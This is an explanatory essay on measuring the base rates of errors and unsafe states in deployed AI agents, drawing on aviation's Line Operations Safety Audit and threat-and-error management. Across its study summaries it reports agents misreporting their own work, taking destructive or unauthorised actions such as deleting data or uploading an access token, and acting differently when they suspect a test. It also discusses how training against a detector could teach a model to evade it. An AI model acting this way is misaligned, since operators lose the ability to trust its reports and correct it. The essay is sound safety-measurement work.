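# Measuring how often deployed AI agents err or enter unsafe states in routine operation

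## Errors in work that ends well

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, make mistakes even in work that ends well. The base rate of such mistakes is the number per unit of ordinary operation, whether or not harm follows. A second base rate counts unsafe states, which are conditions that would have led to harm if something hadn't prevented it. Operators can estimate both from agents' records. Few of these events come to light any other way, because a user who got the right result has little reason to report how the agent reached it. Airlines had the same problem with pilots, and in the 1990s some began putting observers on ordinary flights, a practice now known as the Line Operations Safety Audit. The terms of the error model developed from those observations also apply to agents.

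### Agents, sessions and logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent works in a loop, which Anthropic describes elsewhere as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating. A tool call is a single action the agent takes through a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does until it stops. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds in early 2026, and the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 40 minutes. A session is one continuous piece of work, made up of one or more turns, between an agent and either a user or a scheduler that starts the agent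 at set times.

The log of a session stores the messages, the tool calls and their results and, where the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, calls these records agentic traces and warns that tests which score only the outcome can miss unsafe tool use or a broken rule along the way. Anyone counting errors has to read the tool calls, because the agent's closing summary, which is also in the log, is unreliable. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents obey a long written rulebook, nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, frequently citing the sections it had just violated.

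Suppose a developer asks an agent to empty the test database of an online shop. The project's configuration file, which a colleague edited last week, holds the address of the live database. The agent connects to that address without checking it and prepares a command to delete every table. Before running the command, it lists the tables and finds this morning's orders. The agent closes the connection, finds the right address, empties the test database and reports that it has finished. Any measure of outcomes would count the session as a success because nothing was lost, even though the agent was briefly one command away from deleting the shop's orders.

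### Threat and error management

The aviation model separates the stages of such an episode. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, trace it to a 1994 partnership between the University of Texas and Delta Airlines to learn whether pilots applied their training on everyday flights. The first observation forms covered teamwork. The researchers then added errors and crews' responses to them, and later the conditions around the errors, because an error seemed only partly understandable without its circumstances. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, credit Captain Bruce Tesmer of Continental Airlines with developing the conceptual models.

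In this scheme, a threat is an event or error that arises outside the crew's influence, makes the flight more complex, and needs the crew's attention to maintain safety margins. Thunderstorms are threats, and so are other people's mistakes, such as a dispatcher's wrong fuel figure. Maurino (2005), in *Threat and Error Management (TEM)*, written for the International Civil Aviation Organization's safety programme, adds that some threats are latent, meaning that the crew cannot readily see them and it may take a later analysis to find them. The outdated configuration file is a latent threat.

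An error is an action or inaction by the crew that leads to a deviation from what the crew or the airline intended or expected. This includes deliberate shortcuts as well as slips. Merritt and Klinect distinguish errors, which come "from" the crew, from threats, which come "at" it. Because observers can record only errors they can see, Maurino sorts errors by what the pilot was dealing with at the time, whether that was the aircraft, a procedure or another person. A reader of agent logs is in much the same position, able to see what the agent did but much less sure why.

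Observers then record whether anyone detected the error, who did, how they responded and what resulted. An error that the crew catches in time has no operational consequence. A mismanaged error leads to another error or to an undesired aircraft state. Merritt and Klinect give figures from 4,532 ordinary flights between 2002 and 2006. Crews failed to detect, or did not respond to, about 45% of their errors, but only about 25% of errors had consequences: 6% led to another error and 19% to an undesired state. So at least a fifth of all errors got no response and still had no consequence. An observer who recorded only the errors that crews corrected, or only those with consequences, would have missed a large share of the errors.

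An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from the crew's error, action or inaction and clearly reduces safety margins. Merritt and Klinect describe a crew that means to program an approach to runway 26L but enters 26R. The wrong entry is an error, and so is the cross-check that fails to catch it. The aircraft is in an undesired state once it begins to fly towards the wrong runway. The crew's best response is then to disconnect the autopilot, fly to the correct runway by hand and analyse the mistake afterwards. Maurino distinguishes an undesired state, which is transitional and from which the crew can still return the flight to normal, from an outcome, such as running off the runway, which is an end state that no longer allows recovery.

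### The agent's counterpart

An agent's unsafe intermediate state corresponds to the undesired aircraft state. It is a condition during a task that the agent at least partly caused and that would lead to harm unless something intervened. The table shows the database session alongside Merritt and Klinect's example of a chain of events, with a recovery and an outcome added to their example.

| Element | At the airport | In the database session |
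|---|---|---|
| Threat | Faded signs | A configuration file with the wrong address |
| Error | The crew turns down the wrong runway | The agent connects without checking the address |
| Unsafe state | The aircraft is on a runway where it should not be | The agent has a connection to the live database and a deletion command ready |
| Response | The crew recognises the runway and leaves it | The agent lists the tables and disconnects |
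| Outcome without a response | A collision with another aircraft | The loss of the shop's orders |

The comparison with aircraft is looser in one respect, because instruments show an aircraft's speed and position, whereas an agent's unsafe state can consist of something missing. *MasDrift* (2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for systems in which several agents pass work to one another. A user's limit on what the agents may do can get lost when work is passed on. The agent that finally acts then has no record of the limit, though in many runs it happens to do nothing forbidden. The run is unsafe from the moment the limit is lost, even though each tool call may look fine.

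An agent can err without producing an unsafe state. In one case in *PolicyGuard* (2026), an agent cancels a customer's reservation without first reading its details, but leaves the booking system in the correct state. Skipping that required step was an error, but nothing had to intervene to prevent harm because the cancellation was correct on the facts. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "near-miss" for such cases, where an agent bypasses a policy check and still reaches the right result. *MasDrift* uses the same term for a run in which the limit has vanished but no unauthorised action has followed. The first is an error and the second an unsafe state, so two studies that report "near-miss rates" may have counted different things.

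Errors are common in runs that end with a correct result, at least in tests. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs by three models on a customer-service benchmark in which another model plays the customer. Between 27% and 78% of the runs reported as successes included a violation, such as a misstated policy or an action that the rules did not allow. The range is rough because a language model made most of these judgements and the benchmark itself had faults, including contradictory scoring.

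### Error, unsafe state, harm and exposure

Four quantities are easy to run together, and data from the same agents can put them orders of magnitude apart.

The largest body of evidence on error rates in real programming work comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analysed 20,574 sessions and found 0.132 breakdowns per user turn when developers worked with an agent inside a code editor, and 0.051 when they worked from the command line. Both figures include only breakdowns to which the developer visibly objected, so they omit errors that nobody noticed or that the developer fixed without comment.

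The rate of harm in the same sessions is much lower, and it depends heavily on what counts as harm. Of the 16,118 breakdowns, 90.5% only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4% did system damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven did damage that was hard to reverse, for instance by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. That amounts to about 7 cases of system damage per 100 sessions, or about one in 1,900 sessions if only the eleven are counted. The boundaries between these grades are uncertain, because the model that assigned them matched the human experts' verdict on severity in only 64% of a checked sample.

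Counting only unauthorised actions can miss many unsafe states. In *MasDrift*, under every arrangement of agents, the model configuration called Sol took unauthorised actions in at most 1.5% of runs. In at least 33.5% of runs, the limit on its actions disappeared but no unauthorised action followed. Across the forty combinations of model and arrangement, loss of the limit and unauthorised action were slightly negatively correlated (r = −0.26).

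Exposure is how often an agent takes actions that could do harm, whether or not those actions are correct. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. An irreversible email counts toward exposure even if it is what the user wanted, because a mistake in it could not be undone.

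A careless agent can look safe if it has few opportunities to cause harm. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a simulation study of how agents escape control, distinguishes safe runs, runs with a loss of control, and runs with failures that never became material. Many agents in the study skipped a required check but then had no opportunity to do anything consequential. The model deepseek-v4-flash was safe in 48.3% of its 240 runs, compared with 60.4% for minimax-m2.7, yet it lost control less often (18.8% of runs, compared with 25.0%). If the agents had had more opportunities to act, deepseek-v4-flash might well have lost control more often than minimax-m2.7.

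The rate of harmful actions is roughly the exposure, times the share of exposed actions in which the agent errs, times the share of those errors that nothing stops. Anthropic estimates that 8 in every 1,000 tool calls are irreversible actions. If 1% of those are mistaken and safeguards stop nine mistakes in ten, the result is 8 harmful actions per million tool calls. If the operator then lets the agent take three times as many irreversible actions, such as sending emails, harm triples even though the error rate doesn't change.

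In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) record how often an agent breaks a constraint, whether or not harm is visible, and separately rate the severity of its violations on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Their safety score is one minus the product of frequency and severity. An agent that commits the mildest violations in 10% of tasks therefore gets 0.975, the same as one that commits the gravest in 2.5%, though few operators would regard the two as interchangeable. Rabanser and colleagues leave the score out of their overall reliability average, arguing that averaging hides rare catastrophes.

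### Why a base rate needs a denominator

A base rate is the number of events divided by the amount of ordinary operation in which they could have occurred, measured in sessions, turns, tool calls or hours. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

A list of incidents gives the number of failures but not the number of sessions in which they could have occurred, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, which includes cases where agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to change a production database. Three such events would be alarming in a thousand sessions but a remarkably good record in a hundred million, and nobody can tell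 from the list which is nearer the truth.

The proportions of different failure types within a list are also suspect. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 397 failures from academic papers with 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Planning and reasoning failures are prominent in the papers, while the GitHub records mostly concern execution, tools and infrastructure. The difference may partly reflect what researchers and GitHub users could observe and chose to report.

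The figure also depends on whether one counts undesired aircraft states or the flights that had them. Merritt and Klinect's 4,532 flights contained 2,589 such states, or 0.57 per flight, but only about a third of the flights had any, since some had several. Comparing one airline's average per flight with another's share of affected flights would therefore be misleading.

A benchmark's failure rate has a denominator, but it is not a base rate, because someone chose the tasks. Ordinary work contains such tasks in different proportions, or not at all.

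## The audit of normal flights and what carries over to agent logs

In the early 1990s, airlines assessed pilots in simulators and on line checks, in which an examiner rides along and grades the crew. These assessments were similar to benchmarks, and the pilots knew they were being graded. Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) with several US airlines to learn what crews did on all the other flights. LOSA is a detailed precedent for auditing agents in ordinary use, although it depends on a human observer. Flight-data monitoring, in which airlines search the recordings of routine flights for values outside set limits, is closer in technique to searching agent logs.

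### From a training question to a standard audit

*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) traces the 1994 partnership with Delta to a new course in crew resource management, which covers leadership, communication, workload and cross-checking in the cockpit. Within three months, observers from the airline and the university had sat in on more than 450 ordinary flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) manual, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), dates the project to 1991 instead.

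Continental Airlines ran the first audit of threats and errors in 1996 and used it as a baseline. A repeat in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches that failed the airline's stability criteria. By then ICAO had endorsed LOSA as the main tool for countering human error in flight operations. Demand grew so quickly that the developers set up a private organisation, the LOSA Collaborative, to run audits for airlines and send the anonymised data to the university.

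### How an audit runs

ICAO recommends a steering committee with members from the safety, flight operations and training departments and from the pilots' union. One large airline let its safety department run a similar audit alone. The data were sound, but the other departments felt threatened and took little interest in the findings. A few years later the airline ran a LOSA under joint ownership, and it went well.

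*Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a step-by-step guide that the US Federal Aviation Administration published and still lists as active, calls for the committee to send every pilot a letter at least a month before the first observation. The letter, signed by both management and the pilots' representatives, promises that nobody will use an observation against a crew and that any crew may refuse to be observed. The committee also chooses which fleets to observe, with at least 50 flights in each, and tries to finish all the observations in one to three months. The guide advises an airline that has just had a serious accident to wait at least a year, because its pilots will be too sensitive to observation to behave normally.

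Most observers are active pilots from the airline. At some airlines, management and the union each list acceptable observers, and only people on both lists serve. Outsiders who have worked on audits elsewhere typically make up 10 to 20% of the team. The FAA finds them particularly good at spotting threats that the airline's own staff have stopped noticing.

The observer asks the crew's permission and takes another flight if they decline. The observer sits in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, makes brief notes in a pocket notebook, and interrupts only if the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger. Crews often ask afterwards how they did, but the observer declines to tell them. The observer fills out the full form after leaving the cockpit. Klinect and colleagues report that writing up a single flight can easily take three to four hours, and they try to limit each observer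 to 15 flights to prevent fatigue.

The form has a written narrative of each phase of the flight and worksheets for threats and errors. ICAO's version also includes teamwork ratings and a short interview, held during a quiet part of the flight, in which the observer asks the pilots how they would improve safety.

ICAO's manual treats an error that the crew catches in time as nonexistent for practical purposes, but observers must still record it. Observers do not record a poor briefing that breaks no rule and adds no risk. A decision that no procedure covers counts as an error only if it unnecessarily compromises safety and the observer can also identify at least one of three things: the crew chose not to take a more cautious option, nobody said the decision aloud, or the crew had time to evaluate the decision but used that time badly.

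Observers spend two or three days in a classroom before their first flight. They practise on scripted scenarios or videos and discuss the cases until they all apply the definitions the same way, which the FAA calls calibration. They can take a test at the end. Each observer then makes one or two trial observations and reviews them with the coordinator. The coordinator keeps the good ones, discards any flight the observer can no longer reconstruct, and may drop the observer from the team.

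Even trained observers get codes wrong, because they know flying well but are new to the classification. An analyst therefore checks every code against the narrative, corrects mistakes and adds what the observer missed. Klinect and colleagues encourage observers to write the story of the flight and leave difficult coding for later. The narratives also let analysts ask new questions about old flights.

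A roundtable of three to five people from different parts of the airline and the pilots' association then reviews the recorded threats and errors. The FAA's procedure doesn't allow observers to sit on the roundtable. The group deletes an error if, for example, the observer recorded it because a pilot missed a callout (a phrase said aloud at a set point in the flight) that the airline's manual doesn't require. Statistical analysis starts only after this check. According to ICAO, preparing the data typically takes longer than collecting them.

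The analysis produces a list of targets, such as fewer unstable approaches or a shorter checklist before departure. According to the FAA, if 5% of crews make the same callout error, the problem may be with those crews, but if 50% make it, the problem is probably with the procedure. The airline chooses its own remedies and repeats the audit after about three years.

ICAO reports that at one airline that did this between 1996 and 1998, the share of errors that crews detected and stopped rose from 15% to 55%, and checklist errors fell from 25% to 15%. These gains are hard to interpret because there was no comparison group and the airline had changed its procedures and training to improve the behaviour that observers recorded. The FAA warns that better use of checklists can be cosmetic if crews don't catch more errors as a result. The fall in unstable approaches is better evidence. They dropped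 from 34.2% to 13.1%, although the second audit used stricter criteria, and the airline's flight recorders showed a similar decline.

### What the observers found

The table compares three sets of LOSA results. The last two come from an archive that pools audits from many airlines, so they overlap.

| Results | Flights | Flights with at least one error | Flights with an undesired aircraft state |
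|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, one airline, 1996–98 | 100 flight segments | 74% | Not given |
| Merritt and Klinect, 25 airlines | Over 4,500 | About 80% | About a third |
| Flight Safety Foundation, over 70 airlines, from 1996 | Over 20,000 | Nearly all | About 35% |

The largest set comes from a talk James Klinect gave in late 2013, which the Flight Safety Foundation reported in its magazine. "Nearly all" is a loose phrase from the talk, and the rise from 80% could reflect a different mix of airlines or better observers as easily as worse flying. The share of flights with an undesired state barely changed.

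The mismanagement figure of about 25% is a share of errors, not of flights. About a third of flights had an undesired aircraft state, and every such state results from a mismanaged error, so at least about a third of flights must have included one.

In the figures from Merritt and Klinect, about half of all errors were procedural, such as a missed checklist item, but these made up less than a quarter of the mismanaged errors, meaning those that had consequences. Three-quarters of mismanaged errors involved handling the aircraft or its automation. The descent, approach and landing contained about 40% of all errors and 55% of the mismanaged ones. Counting agents' errors by type alone could obscure the consequential ones, because a few commands sent to the wrong system could go unnoticed among hundreds of skipped checks.

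Observers also recorded what crews handled well. A typical flight had 4.2 threats, only 3% of flights had none, and crews dealt with about 90% of threats without making an error. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) cites studies in which pilots had to intervene on about 20% of flights to manage malfunctions and other problems. A reviewer of agent logs who notes only failures would miss the equivalent information, including how often an agent encounters a missing file or a contradictory instruction and handles it.

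The measured rate of unstable approaches can depend heavily on how they are defined. They occurred on 4% of flights in the 2013 archive, compared with 34.2% of approaches at ICAO's example airline in 1996. That airline counted any approach that missed even one requirement in its procedures, which at the time described what ICAO calls a "perfect approach". The archive's definition covers only the last 1,000 feet in cloud or the last 500 feet in clear conditions, and allows airspeeds from 5 knots below the target to 10 knots above it. Some of the difference may well be real, but nobody could tell how much without recoding one set of flights by the other's rules.

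### Searching the recordings of routine flights

An observer can attend only a small share of flights, but a flight recorder can run on all of them. Flight-data monitoring searches those recordings for exceedances, which are values outside a set limit, such as too fast a descent near the ground. Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) uses the American name, flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), and presents the practice as a way to learn from routine flights instead of accidents. The equivalent for an agent is an automatic rule that searches every log for, say, a deletion outside the project's folder.

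Recordings show how often an exceedance happens and where, but, as ICAO points out, they don't show what the crew did to bring it about. They also miss errors that leave every measurement within its limits. A crew could fly a steady approach to the wrong runway without exceeding any limit on speed or rate of descent. Similarly, a rule that looked only for deletions would have missed the agent's connection to the live database in the earlier example, because the agent connected with an ordinary command and disconnected before deleting anything.

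Agent logs contain much more than flight recordings do. They include the user's words, the agent's replies and sometimes its reasoning, so a reviewer can often reconstruct the events before a dangerous command. A log therefore resembles a flight recording combined with an observer's narrative, and an operator can use it as both. Airlines already combine observer audits with flight-data monitoring. In an FAA example, an audit finds too many unstable approaches, the airline defines them more precisely, and the flight-data programme tracks the new measure until the next audit.

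An operator can follow the same sequence by having people read a sample of complete sessions, writing a rule for each kind of error they find, and running the rules on all the logs. The operator can then count familiar errors every day with little work. The rules won't catch kinds of error that nobody has noticed, so someone has to keep reading whole sessions, including those that no rule has flagged.

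### The ten characteristics applied to agent logs

ICAO and the FAA define LOSA by ten operating characteristics, and ICAO does not count an audit as a LOSA unless it has all ten. Klinect and colleagues divide most of them into those that make pilots trust the process and those that make the airline trust the data. The characteristics that support trust in the data apply to agent logs with little change. Applying those that support pilots' trust requires deciding whose trust matters when the audit covers agents.

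| LOSA characteristic | Does it carry over? | Form it takes with agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of normal flights | Yes | Real work only, without benchmark runs or demonstrations |
| Joint sponsorship by management and pilots | In part | Agreement with the users and staff whose work the logs record |
| Voluntary participation | In part | A right for users to keep their sessions out |
| Confidential data, with no punishment | In part | Protection for users and staff, not for the agent |
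| A form designed around safety | Yes | A codebook, with room for a narrative |
| Trusted, trained and calibrated observers | Yes | Human reviewers and model judges who practise on the same cases |
| A trusted place to keep the data | Yes, with difficulty | Reviewers independent of the team that built the agent |
| A roundtable to check the data | Yes | A check against the instructions and permissions in force at the time |
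| Targets drawn from the data | Yes | Changes to instructions, tools, permissions or the model |
| Feedback to pilots | In part | Results for the people who use and supervise the agent |

The main advantage of logs over an observer in the jump seat is that reviewers can see more of the operation, more often. An operator that stores every session can sample from all of them without scheduling observers in advance. Real work and tests can look alike in a log, so separating them takes some care, a difficulty Anthropic had with its sample of tool calls.

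Reviewers can also reread an agent's session as often as they like. An airline's analyst can recode an observer's narrative, but neither the analyst nor the roundtable can recover an event that the observer never noticed or wrote down. With agent logs, the group that checks the data can return to the original tool calls and add missed errors as well as delete false ones. An engineer can also restart an agent from just before its mistake and run it twenty times to see how often the mistake recurs. This replay requires the same version of the model and a copy of the files and databases as they were at the time, because otherwise the engineer is testing a different situation.

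**Context outside the session.** A cockpit observer sees the weather, hears the radio and can question the crew, but someone reviewing an agent's log sees only what happened in the session. If an agent deletes a folder and the log contains no permission to do so, the reviewer would code the deletion the same way whether the user had agreed it with a colleague by phone or was horrified to discover it an hour later and restored the files from a backup.

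Reviewers can recover some of this context from other records, such as a program's change history or the ticket that assigned the work. For the rest, the operator can use interviews, as LOSA does, to ask a sample of users what they wanted and whether they had to repair anything afterwards, preferably while they still remember. If a case stays unclear, reviewers should be able to mark it as unclear instead of guessing, because a forced choice would hide how much of the final rate depends on missing context.

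**Confidentiality.** LOSA promises pilots confidentiality because those who fear for their jobs won't fly normally, so observers leave out names, flight numbers and dates. The promise seems to have been kept. By 2002 the Texas group had made more than 6,000 observations, and ICAO reports that none had led to a pilot being disciplined. An agent has no job to lose and has been promised no confidentiality, so its operator can restrict, retrain or withdraw it on the evidence of a single session.

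People whose sessions are logged need protection. A session may contain passwords, customers' details and the user's own mistakes, such as an ambiguous request that misled the agent. If managers used the audit to find careless employees, staff could move their riskier work to tools that nobody logs, and the measured error rate would fall without the agents making fewer errors. An agreement modelled on LOSA's would bar managers from using the audit to appraise staff and name the people allowed to read the logs.

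Removing names from agent logs is harder than removing them from a paper form, because a file path or a pasted email can also identify someone. An audit of agents also needs some details that LOSA discards. Without the date and the model version, an analyst can't tell whether last month's update made errors more frequent. The operator might keep the version and the week, but remove details that identify the user or the customer.

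A right to refuse can also leave part of the operation out of the audit. When a crew declines, LOSA observers take another flight. Klinect and colleagues report few refusals, if any, and would suspend an audit in which many crews declined. Users may keep their sessions out of an agent audit because the work is sensitive. The operator should at least count the excluded sessions by type of work, so that readers know what the rate doesn't cover.

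An agent needs no protection from blame, but its training may make the measurement unreliable. If engineers train a model to avoid what a detector flags, the model may learn to avoid the flag while still making the error. For instance, it could learn to write that it has checked an address without checking it. The FAA's worry about cosmetic use of checklists applies more strongly here, because training can act on the very signal the detector uses. A sensible precaution is to keep some detectors and sessions out of training and use them only for measurement.

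The training that calibrates observers carries over to agent logs almost unchanged, and logs make parts of it easier. An airline can't fit all its observers in one cockpit, but every reviewer of agent logs can code the same twenty sessions, compare results and discuss disagreements before starting on the real sample. A language model used as a judge can code the same sessions. Reviewers can repeat the exercise during the audit, because people gradually change how they apply definitions and an updated judge model may apply them differently from the previous version.

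LOSA's use of outsiders is also worth copying, because people who work with an agent every day may no longer see a misleading error message or a badly written instruction as a threat. Outside reviewers would also make the review more independent. In a LOSA, the raw observations can go to a neutral third party, whereas an agent's logs are usually held by its operator or the model's developer, which has an interest in reporting a low rate.

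The FAA's rule about 5% and 50% of crews needs adjusting for agents, because different sessions often run the same model. If 5% of such sessions contain a certain error, there is no group of weaker agents to retrain. The error may come mainly from one kind of task, one faulty tool or one team's way of writing requests, so an analyst should break the rate down by these conditions before recommending a change. If half of all sessions skip the same required step, the instruction may be at fault, just as a callout may be when half of all crews omit it.

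Changes can also take effect much faster with agents. An airline needs about three years to study its results, retrain crews and let new habits settle. An operator can change an agent's instructions for every session overnight, so it can measure again sooner, but its old results also go out of date sooner.

### Behaviour under observation

Pilots who feel judged by an observer may follow procedure more closely than usual, which Merritt and Klinect call an "angel performance". Much of LOSA's method is meant to prevent this, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In the 2013 archive, observers recorded at least one intentional breach of procedure on 49% of flights, and some crews openly discussed the breach in front of them. So crews did not hide everything, but nobody knows how many more shortcuts they take when unobserved. The observed rate is probably too low for errors that a crew can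 choose to avoid.

Flight recorders could provide a check because they run with or without an observer on board. An airline could compare unstable approaches on observed flights with those on similar unobserved flights. ICAO reports a similar decline in observer and recorder data at one airline, which is weaker evidence. It suggests that observers tracked the trend correctly, but they could have done so even if every observed crew had flown somewhat better than usual.

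Unlike an observer in the cockpit jump seat, someone who reads a log after the session can't have affected what happened in it. But models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and that suspicion may change how they act. In a benchmark, this could lead to an underestimate of the error rate in ordinary work. In a real session, the suspicion is mistaken and could raise or lower the error rate. An agent might take extra care because it expects to be graded, or delete a real database because it thinks the data is fake.

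An operator can count how often this happens by searching a random sample of real sessions for statements that the task might be a test. Benchmark figures are a poor substitute because they depend on how artificial the benchmark's tasks look. The count will miss any suspicion the agent doesn't write down, and more still if the operator doesn't store the agent's reasoning. The operator should count separately for each version of the model, since a new version may suspect a test more often or may just be more likely to mention it.

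It is harder to establish whether the suspicion changes behaviour. Comparing sessions with and without such statements won't show this, because a strange request could both arouse suspicion and cause mistakes. A better design replays the same logged sessions in two forms, one with the original details and one with added signs of a test, such as placeholder names or an implausibly tidy set of files. If the agent makes fewer errors in the second form, its benchmark results probably make it look more reliable than it is. However, an isolated copy of a company's systems may look artificial to the agent even without the added signs, in which case both forms would measure behaviour under suspicion.

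Users may react to observation more than agents do. Someone who knows colleagues will read the session might write clearer instructions or approve commands more carefully, and the agent would then make fewer errors for reasons unrelated to the model. An operator that already stores logs with users' consent could test this fairly by comparing sessions from before and after it announces the audit.

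### Human error categories and artificial agents

One objection to applying LOSA to agents is that it rests on a theory of human error. ICAO describes error as "the downside of human cognition", a side effect of flexible thinking and of saving mental effort over long periods. An agent doesn't get tired by the fourth flight of the day or let its mind wander during a checklist, as a pilot might. If the error categories reflect human weaknesses, applying them to an agent could suggest causes that don't exist, and the operator might choose remedies that help pilots but not software.

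LOSA observers code behaviour. The FAA tells them to record what the crew did and how it turned out, without evaluating anyone, and explains that LOSA cannot determine what a pilot was thinking and is not meant to. A crew that omits a checklist item has made a procedural error whether the cause was fatigue, haste or ignorance. A reviewer can apply the same standard to an agent that omits a required check, without taking a view on what goes on inside the model.

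That reply doesn't cover the whole scheme, because some of LOSA's categories refer to what pilots intend or know. In 2002 ICAO listed five types of error, including intentional non-compliance and lack of proficiency, which covers missing knowledge as well as poor flying skills. By 2006 the FAA broadly divided errors into handling, procedural and communication errors, which an observer can identify with less guesswork. But intention stayed in use as a separate label, and observers need a way to recognise it.

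Klinect's solution, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, is to rely on outward signs. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, observers count the misses as one intentional error. They also count an error as intentional when pilots announce that they are going to break a rule. "We try to use observables," he said, and he admitted that the method isn't perfect.

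The same outward signs appear in agent logs, but they may not mean the same thing. A pilot who repeatedly misses a callout has probably stopped bothering with it, but an agent that repeatedly skips a check may have lost the instruction, for example because the session grew too long and the software removed its early messages. A reviewer can record that the omission was repeated, but would need more evidence to call it intentional, such as reasoning in which the agent states the rule and decides to break it. Even then, the written reasoning may not be what caused the omission.

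We also can't assume that errors go together in agents as they do in pilots. In LOSA's archive, flights without an intentional breach averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. This makes intentional breaches a convenient warning sign for airlines. A careless attitude may cause both kinds of error in pilots, but we have no such explanation in advance for agents, so an operator would have to establish the relationship from its own logs before relying on it.

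Categories made for pilots may also leave out errors that pilots rarely make. An agent can report a test that it never ran, or state confidently that it followed a rule it had just broken. Putting such cases in a cockpit category would allow comparison with aviation but describe them badly. The FAA regards threat and error management as suitable for other high-risk jobs, but only after people who know the job have analysed its tasks and drawn up their own lists of threats and errors. When the FAA published its guide in 2006, researchers were still studying whether the method would work for flight dispatchers and air traffic controllers. One major airline had begun exploring a version for its dispatchers in 2002, and early results suggested that the method could transfer.

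## Defining the events to be counted

Reviewers of agent logs need a codebook, meaning written rules for what counts as an event and how to classify it. Changing the wording can change the count even when the agents behave the same way. Tang and colleagues had a language model check candidate breakdowns against a general definition and eight listed reasons for rejecting one. When they removed the list, the share of candidates the model accepted in the same sessions rose from 56% to 74%.

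### The record of one event

A reviewer fills in one record for each error and one for each threat that the agent handled without an error. The fields follow the aviation scheme, with one added for reversibility. The last column of the table codes a case from Tang and colleagues in which a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent repeatedly changed the settings of the service that stored the user accounts.

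| Field | What the reviewer writes | The login case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Any condition the agent did not cause that made error more likely | A configuration tool that can delete and rebuild the user database when settings change |
| Error | What the agent did or omitted, and the instruction, rule or fact it departed from | It changed settings in a way that rebuilt the database, when the task was to add a login method |
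| Noticed by | The agent, the user, an automatic check or nobody | The developer |
| Response | What anyone did about it | The developer reverted the code and told the agent to stop making changes and plan a recovery |
| Resulting state | What was wrong until someone responded | Earlier user data was gone, and a further change would have deleted the database again |
| Reversibility | What undoing it would take | The developer had to recover the system by hand |
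| Outcome | Any harm left at the end, or "unclear" | Unclear, because the log does not show whether the recovery worked |

The reviewer should also note whether the agent told the user what had happened, and which tool calls were involved so that a colleague can check the entry.

Tang and colleagues combine several of these fields into a single grade of severity. They count damage as easy to reverse if someone can undo it within the conversation or with a quick revert, and as hard to reverse if repairing it takes substantial rebuilding. The same deleted database could get either grade, depending on whether the operator had a recent backup. If an operator improved its backups, severity would fall even if its agents kept making the same mistakes. Recording the state and its reversibility separately avoids this problem.

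Definitions also need borderline examples. Tang and colleagues classify the login case as a broken constraint, which they define as ignoring an explicit instruction from the developer. Yet their summary describes a constraint that the agent should have inferred once the data loss became visible. Another reviewer could reasonably call the first deletion a faulty implementation, since the agent attempted the right task but did it wrong. Reviewers have to choose the same label every time, so the codebook should include this case and its agreed label.

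Operators can build their list of categories from their own logs, as Tang and colleagues did. Two researchers separately described 100 breakdowns in their own words and merged the results into a first codebook. A model then labelled every breakdown, and the researchers read ten from each category to find definitions that needed work. They revised four definitions, and later merged one category into another because it covered only 0.11% of cases. They also kept an "other" category with a short description, so that unfamiliar errors weren't forced into an existing category.

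### What the published classifications capture

Tang and colleagues list seven symptoms of breakdowns, which are a good starting point for the error field. An agent may misdiagnose the project, misread what the developer wants, break an explicit constraint, do more than the developer asked, write faulty code, issue a malformed command or misreport its own work. The last category covers the false reports that cockpit categories leave out. About 30% of the breakdowns have more than one symptom, so adding up the labels gives 31% more "errors" than there were breakdowns.

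Their seven causes are less useful for counting. Five are mechanisms: an ambiguous request, a decision to do more than asked, acting before looking at the project, losing earlier context, and a habit that overrides a stated preference. In the aviation scheme, the ambiguous request would be a threat because it comes from the user. The other two are failure to follow a clear instruction for no identifiable reason, and "cannot determine". These two account for 63% of breakdowns, so the cause label explains very little in most cases. A codebook for logs should make this field optional and have reviewers mark whether the cause is visible in the log or inferred, as Tang and colleagues do.

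Unlike Tang and colleagues, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, don't rely on developers' objections. They compare what the agent did with what the task required. Their benchmark has about 7,400 programming tasks and eleven measures:

- Four concern code: invalid syntax, changes to surrounding code, changes to a function's signature (its name and inputs), and changes to code or comments that the agent should have left alone.
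- Four concern files that the agent created, updated or deleted without need, or failed to read when it should have. Reading more files than necessary also counts.
- Two concern the system: unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages, and excessive use of computing resources.
- One concerns whether the agent did the task at all.

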